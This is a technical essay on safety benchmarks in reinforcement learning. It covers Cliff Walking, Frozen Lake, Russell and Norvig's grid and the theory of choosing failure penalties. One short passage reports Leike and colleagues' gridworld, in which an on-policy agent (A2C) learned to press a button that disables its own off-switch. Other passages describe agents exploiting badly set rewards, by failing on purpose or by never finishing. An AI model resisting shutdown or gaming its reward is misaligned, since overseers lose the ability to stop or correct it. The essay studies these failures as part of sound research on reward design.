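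The standard grid can't test for risk aversion once exploration stops. Each route then has one certain return, so its average, worst case and CVaR are equal, and risk-averse and risk-neutral agents should both take the path along the cliff edge.

Researchers still use the standard grid to demonstrate risk aversion. *Beyond Expectation* (Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues, 2026) trained agents with a single adjustable parameter that makes them risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-seeking. Over five training runs each, the final paths averaged 17.0 steps for the risk-averse setting, 15.45 for the neutral one and 15.0 for the risk-seeking one, in the order one would hope for. But two of the comparison methods, which aim to improve the worst 10% of returns and should therefore be cautious, averaged 14.5 and 14.2 steps, fewer than the risk-seeking agent.

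If path length measured caution, those two methods would count as less cautious than an agent designed to seek risk. Jonnalagadda and colleagues note that the grid's transitions are deterministic and that a positive parameter setting doesn't guarantee the shortest route. Their policies choose actions at random with learned probabilities, so the parameter may be responding to that randomness, and differences in how well each method learned may account for the rest. Path lengths alone can't separate these two effects.

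Even an off-policy method can learn the longer path. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) introduces G-learning, which penalizes the agent for committing to particular actions before it has much evidence. Next to the cliff, a safe policy has to rule out "down" almost completely, and early in learning that commitment carries a large penalty. The agent therefore favors the open ground further up, and in the paper's tests G-learning avoided the cliff even better than Expected SARSA. To find out why an agent takes the longer path, a tester has to look at how it learned.

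### When it helps to plan for one's own mistakes

SARSA's detour has practical value because real controllers make mistakes, and one that plans around its own error rate is safer than one that assumes perfect execution. *Language-Conditioned Offline RL for Multi-Robot Navigation* (2024) argues that this applies to robots, since a single mistake can send the Q-learning agent over the edge and the supposedly inferior SARSA policy can do better in practice. The robots in that work learn from recorded data, so their SARSA update uses the recorded actions and allows for the mistakes of whoever or whatever produced the data, rather than the robots' own.

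*Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited* (Shani, Efroni and Mannor, 2018) makes this idea an explicit objective, which is to find the policy that does best when a fixed share of its actions will be random. It also measures how much a random action hurts performance in a given state, defined as the average loss from taking one random action there and acting optimally afterwards. In the cell above the fifth cell of the cliff, the best action is worth −7 and a random one averages −34.5, so the loss is 27.5, compared with 1 in the cell one row further up.

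Shani and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal under this objective does at least as well when the share of random actions falls. The table above is consistent with this, as the middle route improves from about −21 to −15 when exploration stops. The proof covers agents that mix in random actions at a fixed rate, as in epsilon-greedy, but not agents that explore by adding noise to a continuous action, such as a steering angle. For those agents, Shani and colleagues show that removing the noise can make the result worse, although it usually helped in their robot simulations.

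Planning for mistakes can also make a learner too cautious. In one of their experiments, a modified cliff grid has two halves joined by a narrow passage, with a tiny reward available in the first half. Falling ends the episode. When 30% of actions are random, the best policy under the new objective is to stay in the first half and never try for the goal. They got better results by using their knowledge of the map to cut the share of random actions to 10% in and around the passage.

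The whisky and gold experiment gives the clearest evidence that this kind of planning can matter for safety. Drinking the whisky earns the agent 5 points and raises its exploration rate to 0.9. From then on, it moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.325 and in each of the others with probability 0.225. In open ground, it advances about a tenth of a cell per step on average and loses 1 point per step, so the step penalties soon cancel the 5 points.

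Leike and colleagues tested this with Rainbow, a deep-learning algorithm based on Q-learning. They trained one version with its usual update and another with a SARSA update, for a million steps each. The exploration rate was 0.2 until the agent drank the whisky. The SARSA version learned to walk around the flask, while the usual version drank from it and scored lower. The usual version had learned what the best policy would earn after the whisky, which is nearly as much as before, but it could no longer follow that policy after drinking.

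This is stronger evidence than Cliff Walking in one respect, because the agent's own choice damages its ability to act, and only the on-policy version takes that damage into account. In Cliff Walking, the exploration rate is a setting that the tester can turn down later. But this example is still a single small grid, and the SARSA agent is again maximizing average return.

Rainbow normally learns from several consecutive rewards at a time, but Leike and colleagues had to limit it to one. When it used three, it quickly learned to avoid the whisky, because those rewards reflect some of the agent's random moves. An agent documented as off-policy may therefore be partly on-policy, so testers have to check its settings to know which effect to expect.

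On-policy learning isn't always safer. In another grid by Leike and colleagues, the agent has to pass through a cell where it has a 50% chance of being switched off for the rest of the episode. It can prevent this by taking a longer path over a button that disables the switch, but the designers want it to leave the button alone. A2C, an on-policy method, learned to press the button. Rainbow didn't, once they had made sure it learned from the action it was forced to take instead of the one it had chosen.

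An on-policy learner adapts to whatever interferes with its actions. This is useful when the interference comes from its own random exploration, but harmful when it comes from an operator switching it off.

### The slippery version

The slip option adds the environmental randomness that the standard grid lacks. According to EnvPool, the agent moves in its chosen direction or in either perpendicular direction, each with probability 1/3. An agent that chooses "right" on the edge therefore has a one-in-three chance of falling at every step, so one might expect even the best policy to fall fairly often.

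In fact, there is a policy that never falls:

- At the start, choose "left". The agent bumps into the wall or slips up or down, and only the slip up moves it. It can't slip right into the cliff.
- In the ten cells directly above the cliff, choose "up". The agent goes up, left or right, but never down.
- Everywhere else, choose "right". In the last column, this means pushing against the wall until a series of slips carries the agent down to the goal.

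The policy is slow, taking an average of roughly 70 steps by my estimate, for a return of about −70. The number of steps varies a lot between episodes, but every episode ends at the goal without a fall.

Even a risk-neutral agent would avoid falls rather than accept a few to get there faster. In a cell above the cliff, "up" leads up, left or right. Each of the other three actions keeps two of those outcomes and replaces the third with a fall, which is far worse because it loses the agent 100 points and sends it back to the start. At the start, "left" and "up" both have a one-in-three chance of moving the agent up, but "up" also has a one-in-three chance of causing a fall.

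So the policy with the best average return never falls either. Risk-neutral and risk-averse agents may still differ in how much variation in the number of steps they accept, but both have reason to avoid the cliff. The standard slip option makes the grid harder, but it doesn't test whether an agent will give up average return for safety. If a trained agent still falls with exploration switched off, it hasn't learned the best policy, whatever its attitude to risk.

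With a lower slip rate, the best choice would again depend on the agent's risk aversion. Suppose the agent moves as intended 90% of the time and slips to each side 5% of the time. If it chooses "up" at the start, it loses about 6.6 points on average before it gets away, including losses from occasional falls. Choosing "left" and waiting for a slip upwards removes the danger but takes 20 steps on average. A risk-neutral agent should choose "up", and a sufficiently risk-averse one should wait. The documented option only turns slip on or off, so a tester would have to change the environment's code to lower the rate. *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR* (2026) make a similar change so that the slip depends on the agent's row.

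## Frozen Lake worked through: holes that carry no penalty

No policy on the standard 4 by 4 map of Frozen Lake always reaches the goal without falling, as one does in slippery Cliff Walking. Even a perfect agent falls in more than one episode in six, so a tester who sees a trained agent fall that often may be looking at the best possible policy.

The agent starts in the top-left corner of a map with four holes and has to reach the goal in the bottom-right corner. By default, the Farama Foundation's version uses the same slip rule as slippery Cliff Walking, so the agent moves in the chosen direction or either perpendicular one with probability 1/3 each. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. Everything else gives 0, including falling into a hole and running out of time after 100 steps.

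### The best an agent can do

Without a time limit or discounting, the value of a cell is the chance of reaching the goal from it. The table gives the best action and the best possible chance for each cell, with cells numbered from 0 to 15 by row.

| 0 (start): left, 14/17 | 1: up, 14/17 | 2: up, 14/17 | 3: up, 14/17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4: left, 14/17 | 5: hole | 6: left, 9/17 | 7: hole |
| 8: up, 14/17 | 9: down, 14/17 | 10: left, 13/17 | 11: hole |
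| 12: hole | 13: right, 15/17 | 14: down, 16/17 | 15: goal |

As in slippery Cliff Walking, the best policy is for the agent to push away from the hazards and let the slips carry it forward. In cell 4, for instance, the agent pushes left into the edge of the map because the cell to its right is a hole. Episodes average about 49 steps.

The values come from one Bellman equation per cell. Three of them are:

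- v(14) = 1/3 × [1 + v(13) + v(14)]
- v(10) = 1/3 × [v(9) + v(6) + v(14)]
- v(6) = 1/3 × [0 + v(2) + v(10)]

The 1 in the first equation comes from the slip from cell 14 into the goal, and the 0 in the last comes from the hole to the left of cell 6. Putting the table's values into the last equation gives (14/17 + 13/17) / 3 = 9/17, which matches the table's value for cell 6.

Under the best policy, 3/17 of episodes (17.6%) end in a fall, and every fall happens in cell 6. That cell lies between two holes, so every action there has at least a one-in-three chance of a fall. The agent can't be sure of avoiding it. In cell 9, the only action that can't lead straight into a hole is "down", which may slip the agent into cell 10. In cell 10, the only such action is "left", which may slip the agent up into cell 6.

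A worked solution by computer, *FrozenLake v1 DP demo*, arrives at the same figures in decimals, with 0.8235 for the start.

### What "solved" means here

The 100-step limit lowers the best possible average further, because some careful episodes run out of time. GitHub's *FrozenLake* (2021), a proposed correction to the environment's code, calculated that average as about 0.74 by working backwards from the last step. At the time, the code listed 0.78 as the score for solving the task, which no agent could achieve in the long run. An old wiki page, GitHub's *FrozenLake v0*, listed an average of 0.9 over 100 episodes, which is unattainable even without a step limit.

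According to EnvPool, an agent currently needs an average score of 0.70 to "solve" Frozen Lake. It can therefore fail in 30% of episodes, and all of those failures could be falls into holes. The threshold is also close enough to the best achievable average that chance can affect whether an agent reaches it. *FrozenLake v1 DP demo* ran the same optimal policy for two sets of 100 episodes and got averages of 0.77 and 0.70.

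The time limit can change the best policy as well as its score. From cell 2, the safe route goes back along the top row and down the left side, and takes at least eight steps. The route through cell 6 takes at least four. With fewer than eight steps left, an agent in cell 2 can reach the goal only through cell 6, and it loses nothing by trying because a fall is penalized no more than a timeout. But the standard agent observes only its cell, not the number of steps left.

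### The policy that never falls

An agent that always chooses "up" stays in the top row, because it can only bump into the upper edge or slip sideways. It never falls into a hole or reaches the goal, so it scores 0 in every episode.

A learning program could end up with this policy even if its value estimates were perfect. All four cells in the top row have the same value, 14/17. At the start, "up" looks exactly as good as "left" because both lead only to cells from which the agent could still reach the goal 82.4% of the time. But an agent that keeps choosing "up" never reaches it. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (Lee and Ryu, 2025) describes this as a general problem of learning without discounting, where a policy can choose an action with the highest optimal value in every state and still not be optimal.

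The solver in *FrozenLake v1 DP demo* avoided the trap more or less by accident. It stopped slightly before its values had converged, so the start's value was a few millionths higher than that of the cell to its right, and the value of the cell below the start was slightly higher still. These differences broke the tie in favor of "left".

### Adding a penalty for the holes

The obvious remedy for falls is to penalize them. The environment's reward schedule argument sets the rewards for reaching the goal, a hole and ordinary ice, so the schedule (1, −c, 0) gives a penalty of c for each fall.

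On this map, a penalty c for falling into a hole doesn't change the best policy until c is large. That policy reaches the goal with probability 14/17 and falls with probability 3/17, so its average return is 14/17 − 3c/17. This is positive as long as c is below 14/3, or about 4.67 times the reward for reaching the goal. Above that, the average return is negative, and the agent does better by staying in the top row for a return of 0 instead of heading for the goal.

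There is no intermediate policy between staying in the top row and heading for the goal, because the top row is the only part of the map where an agent can avoid the holes forever. A policy that depends only on the agent's current cell either keeps it in the top row forever or eventually lets it leave, and with no time limit an agent that leaves is certain to end up in the goal or a hole. If it reaches the goal with probability p and the penalty for a hole is c, its average return is p − c(1 − p), which increases with p for any penalty. The best policy that leaves the top row is therefore the one with the highest p, which the agent was already following when the holes carried no penalty. A larger penalty can't make the agent more careful on the way to the goal, because no other policy that leaves the top row has a lower chance of ending in a hole.

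The switch is also abrupt in that a tiny change in the policy can sharply lower the average return. With a penalty of 10, always choosing "up" returns 0. If the agent instead has a one-in-a-million chance of choosing "down" each time it is in cell 2, it will eventually leave the top row given unlimited time, and its average return is then at best −16/17, or about −0.94. Lee and Ryu show that jumps like this can occur without discounting, and that discounting removes them.

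A penalty creates a trade-off between average return and safety, which the default map lacks. With c = 3, a risk-neutral agent should set out, for an average return of 5/17, or about 0.29. An agent that ranks policies by the worst 5% of episodes should stay in the top row for any penalty above 0. If it sets out, at least 17.6% of episodes end in a fall, so the worst 5% would all be falls.

Whether a large penalty leads to hiding depends on how hiding is penalized. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, study problems in which the agent may end up in a state from which it can't reach its goal. In their model, an agent that gives up receives the same penalty as one that hits a dead end. As the penalty grows, the best policy becomes the one with the highest chance of reaching the goal, which on Frozen Lake is the careful route. A tester who wants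 a large hole penalty without making the agent hide could likewise penalize timeouts as much as falls.

### Discounting, time limits and step costs

Real experiments usually have at least one of these, and each of them creates some of the middle ground that the plain version lacks.

A discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards worth less. For γ = 0.99, the best policy without a penalty is still the one in the table. For γ = 0.9 or 0.95, it changes in cell 2, where the agent pushes left and risks slipping down into cell 6, because the longer route would shrink the reward too much. The share of episodes that end in a fall rises from 17.6% to 22.0% (9/41). A small penalty does help here, since at γ = 0.9 anything above about 0.21 makes the agent take the safe route again. The penalty at which the agent stops trying to reach the goal is lower than before, about 4.59 for γ = 0.99 and 4.03 for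 γ = 0.9, because falls happen slightly sooner than arrivals on average.

So the discount factor affects safety on this map, though papers seldom treat it as a safety setting. For example, *Optimality-based Analysis of XCSF Compaction in Discrete Reinforcement Learning* (2020) sets it to 0.95 on the larger 8 by 8 map to create time pressure.

A time limit has a similar effect on an agent that can observe how many steps remain. For an agent still at the start with six steps left, setting out is worthwhile only if the penalty is below 2. The threshold is close to 14/3 when plenty of time is left. At a penalty of 3, the agent should therefore set out early in the episode but give up later if it is still near the start.

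A penalty for every step has the opposite effect. Without a time limit, staying in the top row forever adds up to an unlimited penalty, so the agent has to end the episode somehow. The careful route takes about 49 steps, so a penalty of 0.01 per step cancels more than half of its average reward of 0.82. Falling into a hole may be the quickest way to end the episode. An agent can reach the hole between cells 1 and 4 in six steps on average if it heads for either cell and then chooses a move that lets it slip into the hole.

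### Different lakes under one name

Researchers have changed nearly every rule of Frozen Lake while keeping the name. *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (Wu and Sims, 2026) uses the 8 by 8 map with +10 for the goal, −10 for a hole and −1 for each step. The shortest route takes 14 steps, so the best possible return is about −4, lower than the 0 that a fall into a hole earns under the default rules. A return of −24 could be a success after 34 steps or a fall after 14. Wu and Sims report average returns, which suits their study of how simple a policy can be, but readers cannot calculate a failure rate from them.

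The same rewards would backfire on the slippery 4 by 4 map, where an agent would score higher by deliberately jumping into a hole (about −16 on average) than by taking the safest route to the goal (about −42).

*Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhou, 2025) keeps the holes in their usual places but lets an agent that falls in climb out. Each attempt succeeds with a fixed probability, which ranges from 0.1 to 0.8 across the experiments. Wang and Zhou point out that when escape is easy, going through a hole can be a worthwhile shortcut. They measure regret, the gap between the agent's value and the best possible value, so lower is better and a fall matters only for the time it wastes. Their most cautious setting did best when the escape probability was 0.1, and a milder one did best at 0.6 and 0.8.

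Wang, Lin and Zhou (2025), in *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions*, make escaping a hole much harder, with a probability of 0.02, and report results as a loss. The best possible loss is about 32.5, and their methods come close to it. In *QnRL* (2026), the agent loses 0.2 for entering a hole but can walk on from it, and each ordinary step costs 0.01. The agent can score 0.76 either by going straight through a hole to the goal in six steps or by reaching the goal in 25 steps without a fall. In *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* (2022), the agent instead returns to the start after a fall and gets a small reward for every step that doesn't end in a hole.

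Even plain success rates aren't comparable across maps, because the best achievable rate differs. On the standard 8 by 8 map, an agent with unlimited time can reach the goal in every episode, under the same slip rule that makes a 17.6% failure rate unavoidable on the small map. The top two rows and the right-hand column have no holes, so the agent can go along the top, pushing up whenever it slips into the second row, and then push right against the edge until slips carry it down to the goal. With the 200-step limit, the best possible average is about 0.91, by the calculation in GitHub's *FrozenLake*, and EnvPool lists 0.85 as the threshold for solving the map. A 10% fall rate would therefore be impossible on the small map without a time limit, but mediocre on the large one.

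Moving the holes can have the same effect at the original size. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) keeps the 4 by 4 grid and the standard slip but uses seven other layouts with two holes each. In the layout with holes at cells 4 and 5, an agent that pushes up until it reaches cell 2, and right from then on, will reach the goal without risking a fall. The official tutorial, Pierré's *Frozenlake benchmark*, generates its maps at random in sizes from 4 by 4 to 11 by 11, so its 4 by 4 map may not be the standard one either.

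Testers can also reduce the slip. *What are my options?* (2025) gives the intended direction a probability of 0.9 on a 10 by 10 map. On the standard small map, that setting would let an agent with unlimited time cut its falls to about 0.03% of episodes. But the safe route relies on slips to make progress, and with so few slips it would take far longer than 100 steps. An agent that heads straight for the goal, down the left side and along the bottom, falls in about 11% of episodes. The reduced-slip version is therefore a better test of caution than the original, provided the tester sets the time limit and the hole penalty with the choice between these two routes in mind.

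*Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a much larger lake, a continuous space of 36 by 36 cells that the agent crosses by accelerating and braking. Holes take up about a third of it, and walls force the agent onto a winding route 123 cells long. PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, never reached the goal there, but this result doesn't show how PPO would do on the 16-cell lake.

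## Setting the penalty for failure

The effect of a failure penalty depends on its size relative to the penalty for each step, the reward for success and the reward for doing nothing. Multiplying every reward by ten, for example, leaves the best policy unchanged. An agent does best by failing on purpose if the failure penalty is too small, and may do best by not attempting the task if it is too large, as on Frozen Lake. The thresholds below describe the best policy for a given set of rewards, but a learning agent may not find that policy.

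### When failing is the cheapest way out

Suppose each step costs s, the goal is n steps away, and a hazard that ends the episode is one step away. Walking to the goal costs ns in total, and entering the hazard costs s plus the penalty P. The hazard is therefore the better choice whenever

P < (n − 1)s

If each step subtracts 1 from the score and the goal is 14 steps away, a penalty of 10 is too small, because the agent scores −11 by entering the hazard on its first step and −14 by reaching the goal. In general, if the goal is n steps away and each step subtracts s, the penalty must exceed (n − 1)s. A reward g for reaching the goal lowers this threshold to (n − 1)s − g. Random slips raise it, because the agent then needs more steps on average to reach the goal.

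The standard example comes from Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. A robot starts in the bottom-left corner of a grid four squares wide and three high, with a wall filling the second square of the middle row. The episode ends with a reward of +1 in the top-right corner or −1 in the square below it. Every other square gives a reward of r. The robot moves as intended 80% of the time and slips to each side 10% of the time. Two five-step routes lead to the +1, one up the left side and along the top, the other along the bottom and up past the −1.

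Gao (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, describes the best policy for five ranges of r, with boundaries at −1.6284, −0.4278, −0.0850, −0.0221 and 0. These values come from the textbook's third edition. The fourth edition replaces the four negative values with −1.6497, −0.7311, −0.4526 and −0.0274, so it helps to name the edition when quoting a threshold.

*Making Complex Decisions*, a set of problems for the textbook from AIMA Exercises, includes a hint that the value of any fixed policy is a straight line in r. This makes it possible to check the values of r at which the best policy changes. At r = 0, a policy's value is the chance of ending in +1 minus the chance of ending in −1, and the slope of the line is the average number of steps. In the middle of the range, the route along the bottom is worth 0.622 + 5.91r and the route up the left side is worth 0.929 + 6.33r. The lines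 cross at about r = −0.73, and below that the robot should take the bottom route.

Solving the whole grid in this way, without discounting, gives the following results for a robot that begins at the start square.

| Reward per step, r | Best policy from the start | Episodes that end in −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Below −1.650 | Along the bottom and into the −1 | 89% |
| −1.650 to −1.564 | The same, but heads for +1 if it slips into the square left of the −1 | 79% |
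| −1.564 to −0.731 | Along the bottom, then up past the −1 | 19% |
| −0.731 to −0.453 | Up the left side and along the top | 3.6% |
| −0.453 to −0.085 | The same, but turns back if it slips into the corner below the −1 | 2.7% |
| −0.085 to −0.027 | The same, but also turns back after a slip onto the bottom row | 1.4% |
| −0.027 to 0 | The same, but pushes against the wall if it slips beside the −1 | 0% |
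| Above 0 | Never finishes | 0% |

The calculation reproduces all four of the fourth edition's figures. It also reproduces the third edition's −0.0850 and −0.0221, though at −0.0221 the best policy changes only in the corner below the −1, which a robot following that policy from the start no longer reaches. The best policy does not change at −1.6284 or −0.4278.

The penalty is −1 in every row, yet the share of episodes that end in failure ranges from 0% to 89%. The result depends on both the penalty and the step cost, so a test report that gives only the penalty is incomplete.

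### When surviving is worth more than finishing

The last row of the table shows the opposite error. Gao notes that when every step gives a positive reward, the best policy avoids both exits, including the good one.

Discounting limits the incentive to keep collecting a per-step bonus instead of finishing, but doesn't remove it. A bonus of b on every step is worth b/(1 − γ) to an agent that never finishes. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.1 is worth 10, while the reward for reaching the goal is 1. The break-even bonus is 0.01 however far away the goal is, because the agent also collects the bonus on the way there.

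In Walker2d, a robot that stands still for the full 1,000 steps receives 1,000 points, 1 for each step it stays upright. Each step also adds the robot's forward speed in meters per second, so a robot walking at 1 meter per second receives 2 points a step. At that speed, it has to stay upright for more than 500 steps to outscore a robot that never moves.

The bonus also makes a penalty harder to test, because it already discourages falling. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, therefore removed it from three walking robots, Hopper, Ant and Humanoid, before testing their own penalty. They also ran a standard method with the bonus restored for comparison. Testing the bonus and the penalty separately is a good control for any study of penalties on these robots, since otherwise the tester can't tell which one kept the robot upright.

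A large penalty can make inaction attractive even without a bonus. If success gives a reward of g, failure gives a penalty of P, and doing nothing gives 0, an attempt is worthwhile only if its probability of success exceeds P/(P + g). That probability is 50% when the penalty equals the reward, 91% when the penalty is ten times the reward, and 99% when it is a hundred times the reward. On Frozen Lake, where the best possible success rate is 14/17, this rule gives the 14/3 threshold.

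Early in training, an agent succeeds far less often than the best policy, so doing nothing can score higher for a while even when the penalty is well chosen. In Bipedal Walker, completing the course earns about 300 points and falling loses 100, so a robot that falls in the first third ends with a negative score and would have done better to stand still at the start. If the penalty were 1,000, a robot that fell immediately in every failed attempt would have to finish about 77% of its attempts to average zero.

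In Lunar Lander, the equivalent is hovering. Suppose a craft just above the pad can hover by firing its main engine on half of the frames, losing 0.3 points each time. With γ = 0.99, hovering forever is worth −15. Ignoring the small shaping rewards that remain, an attempt to land is worth +100 if it succeeds and −100 if it fails, so it must succeed about 43% of the time to be better than hovering. Without discounting, hovering for 1,000 frames loses 150 points, which is worse than a certain crash. The discount factor can therefore determine whether an agent that lands poorly hovers or crashes. The logged score for hovering (−150) is undiscounted, so it doesn't show what hovering is worth to the agent (−15).

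Both kinds of inaction increase the number of timeouts. If the crash rate falls while timeouts rise, it is a sign that the agent is avoiding the task along with the hazard.

### How large a penalty is always enough

Testers rarely know the exact threshold. For environments without randomness, Thomas and colleagues derive a formula that gives a sufficient penalty from a few general facts.

They begin with the problem that failure can become unavoidable before it happens. A car that is too close to a pedestrian to stop hasn't hit anyone yet, but no action can prevent the collision. They call such a state irrecoverable and assume that a violation follows within H steps of entering one. In the car example, H is the braking time. After a violation, the agent receives a reward of −C on every step forever.

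The derivation compares the best case after an unsafe action with the worst case after a safe one:

1. After an unsafe action, the agent can collect the highest reward, r_max, for at most H steps before the penalties start. Its return is at most [r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H]/(1 − γ).
2. After a safe action, the agent can stay safe forever. Even if it gets the lowest reward, r_min, on every step, its return is r_min/(1 − γ).
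3. The safe action is certain to be better if the first quantity is smaller than the second, which means that

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

For rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C has to exceed about 1.21 if H is 10, and about 4.46 if H is 100. Most benchmarks end the episode at a failure and subtract a penalty once. The equivalent single penalty is C/(1 − γ), or about 121 and 446. Other discount factors give very different results:

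| Discount factor γ | Single penalty, failure within 10 steps | Single penalty, failure within 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 47 | 753,000 |
| 0.99 | 121 | 446 |
| 0.999 | 1,020 | 1,210 |

A low discount factor gives little weight to a penalty 100 steps away, so the penalty has to be very large. But raising the discount factor also gives more weight to a long run of bad future rewards, and the penalty has to outweigh their total.

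A penalty that satisfies the general formula is large enough, but a smaller one usually works too. Suppose the goal is 13 steps away, the agent loses 1 point per step, and a hazard is next to it. The simple rule from the start of the section requires a penalty above 12. With γ = 0.99, the general formula requires about 101, because it also covers an agent that never reaches the goal and keeps losing a point per step.

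*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves a more general result using the viability kernel, the set of all states from which some controller can avoid failure forever. For example, a car leaves the kernel once it can no longer brake in time. If the dynamics are deterministic and there is an upper limit on how long a system outside the kernel can take to fail, some finite penalty always makes the best policy stay inside the kernel. Any larger penalty also works, and doesn't affect how well that policy does its task.

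In a deterministic world, an agent that can avoid the hazard never incurs the penalty, so raising it from 1,000 to a million changes nothing on the paths the agent takes. It only lowers the value of states outside the kernel.

A small example in the paper shows both effects of the discount factor at once. A robot on a shelf loses 1 point per unit of time until it reaches the far end, but earns 1 point per unit of time while falling off the near end. This is a deliberately bad reward. If crossing the shelf takes 5 units and a fall lasts 1, the smallest safe penalty is

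p* = τ(2 − e^(−5/τ))e^(1/τ) − τ

where τ measures how far ahead the agent looks. The penalty has to be about 59 for τ = 0.2, 4.2 for τ = 1.5, and 5.4 for τ = 10.

Massiani and colleagues also describe how the rest of the reward affects the penalty required. Positive rewards inside the kernel and negative rewards outside it never raise the penalty. Positive rewards outside the kernel can raise it, and so can negative rewards inside it, which step costs usually are. They demonstrate this on a simplified satellite that has to hold its orbit without crashing or drifting out of radio range. If the only reward is 1 point at the exact target, any penalty above 0 is enough. When they reward the satellite for being near the target height, whatever its speed, the required penalty is 111, because a satellite passing through too fast to stop also collects the reward. When they subtract points for high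 speed and thruster use, the required penalty is 136.

By this standard, a survival bonus inside the kernel is harmless because it can only make failure less attractive. But it can still keep the agent from completing its task, as with the robot that never leaves the grid. The theorem guarantees the best safe policy only for the reward as written, so the designer still has to write a reward that reflects the intended task.

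They also suggest penalizing the earliest sign of an inevitable failure. In the table above, with γ = 0.99, shortening the delay from 100 steps to 10 reduces the sufficient penalty from 446 to 121. For the car, this would mean penalizing a speed at which it can no longer stop in time, as well as the collision.

### What slip does to the guarantee

The deterministic result doesn't apply unchanged to Frozen Lake, because every agent that tries to cross the small map incurs the penalty in some episodes, so the size of the penalty always affects its expected return. Massiani and colleagues expect their result to extend to random environments if the kernel is replaced by the set of states from which a controller can prevent failure under any disturbance. On the small map, that set is the top row. A penalty above 14/3 does keep the agent there, but the agent then never reaches the goal.

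A designer who would accept falls in some episodes, but fewer than 17.6%, can't achieve this by adjusting the penalty, because without discounting or a time limit the best policy switches directly from setting out to staying put. An agent that set out in 28% of episodes and stayed in the top row in the rest would fall in 5%, but this policy would be optimal only at a penalty of exactly 14/3, where setting out, staying put and any mixture of the two are equally good. Massiani and colleagues make the same point with a two-action example and conclude that penalties alone are a poor tool when the designer accepts some risk. A limit on cost suits that case better.

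Thomas and colleagues outline an extension of their formula to random environments. Let p be the risk of eventual failure that the designer tolerates, and q the lowest chance that an action riskier than this leads to failure within H steps. One of their conditions on the penalty is

C > [r_max(1 − qγ^H) − (1 − p)r_min]/(qγ^H − p)

If p is 1%, q is 50%, H is 10 and γ is 0.99, with rewards between −1 and 1, the formula gives a single penalty of about 348, compared with 121 in the deterministic case. But the denominator has to be positive, so q must be larger than p. The paper remarks that q can't be larger than p, and in that case no penalty satisfies the condition for these rewards. The formula is usable only where actions divide clearly into some that are nearly safe and others that are very likely to fail soon. Many slippery grids have no such division, because an action can carry almost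 any level of risk.

Randomness in the policy also weakens the guarantee. Some popular algorithms reward the agent for varying its actions, so even their best policy gives unsafe actions some probability. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) extends the finite-penalty theorem to such policies. For any tolerance δ above 0, the best policy is δ-safe once the penalty exceeds some finite value, though this is a weaker condition than never leaving the kernel. With epsilon-greedy exploration, no penalty can prevent the agent from taking unsafe actions at random.

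### The Minmax penalty

In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) look for the Minmax penalty, the smallest penalty that makes the best policy as safe as possible, including in environments with slip. They call a policy safe if no other policy has a lower chance of ending in a hazard, so the definition still works where hazards can't always be avoided. They assume no discounting and that hazards end the episode.

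The formula uses two properties of the environment. The diameter, D, is the largest average number of steps that any policy can take to finish an episode, from any starting state. The controllability, written K here, measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. For each pair of different policies, it takes the state in which their chances of ending safely differ most, and K is the smallest such difference over all pairs. If the rewards lie between r_min and r_max, the reward for entering a hazard should be below

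(r_min − r_max) × D/K

or below r_min, if that is lower. A larger environment needs a larger penalty because the agent may have to collect more bad rewards on the way to the goal. More slip lowers K, and so also calls for a larger penalty.

In their chain-walk example, the hazard is one step from the start and the goal is two steps away, through a middle state. Each step gives −1. Without slip, the agent gets −2 for walking to the goal, so it prefers to enter the hazard unless doing so gives less than −2. The formula gives the same threshold with D = 2 and K = 1.

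Now let each action at the start have the opposite effect with probability p, and let the agent fail to leave the middle state with probability p on each step. For p below one half, the safer action leads to the hazard with probability p and the other action with probability 1 − p, so K = 1 − 2p. The safer action is better when the penalty exceeds 1 + 1/(1 − p).

| Slip probability p | Penalty actually needed | Minmax formula |
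|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 2.33 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 2.67 | 10 |
| 0.49 | 2.96 | 100 |

The formula is always large enough, but as p approaches one half it goes to infinity while the penalty actually needed stays below 3.

The paper's main theorem also states that a penalty smaller than the formula's always leads to an unsafe policy. The table contradicts this, since a penalty of 5 is enough at p = 0.4. So does one of the paper's own chain-walk experiments, in which Nangue Tasse and colleagues report that a smaller penalty that leaves out the diameter was sufficient when p was close to one half.

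Frozen Lake is a more striking counterexample. The careful route alone averages about 49 steps, so the diameter is at least 49, and K can't be more than 1. The formula therefore asks for a penalty of at least 49 times the goal reward. Yet with no penalty at all, the best policy that finishes is already the safest one that finishes. (Strictly, K is 0 on this map and the formula gives no answer, because choosing "down" instead of "left" at the start is exactly as safe. The paper seems to intend the smallest difference other than 0, since it ignores choices that make no difference in the chain-walk.)

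The other half of the theorem, that a penalty above the Minmax value is always safe, depends on an assumption that many benchmarks don't meet. The theorem covers only policies that are certain to finish, because it assumes that going on forever would bring an unlimited loss. On Frozen Lake, a penalty of 49 would produce an agent that stays in the top row at no loss, and the theorem wouldn't apply to it. Adding a small loss per step restores the assumption if episodes can go on forever. With a time limit or a discount factor, the total loss from waiting is finite, and a large enough penalty for failure can still make waiting the best option.

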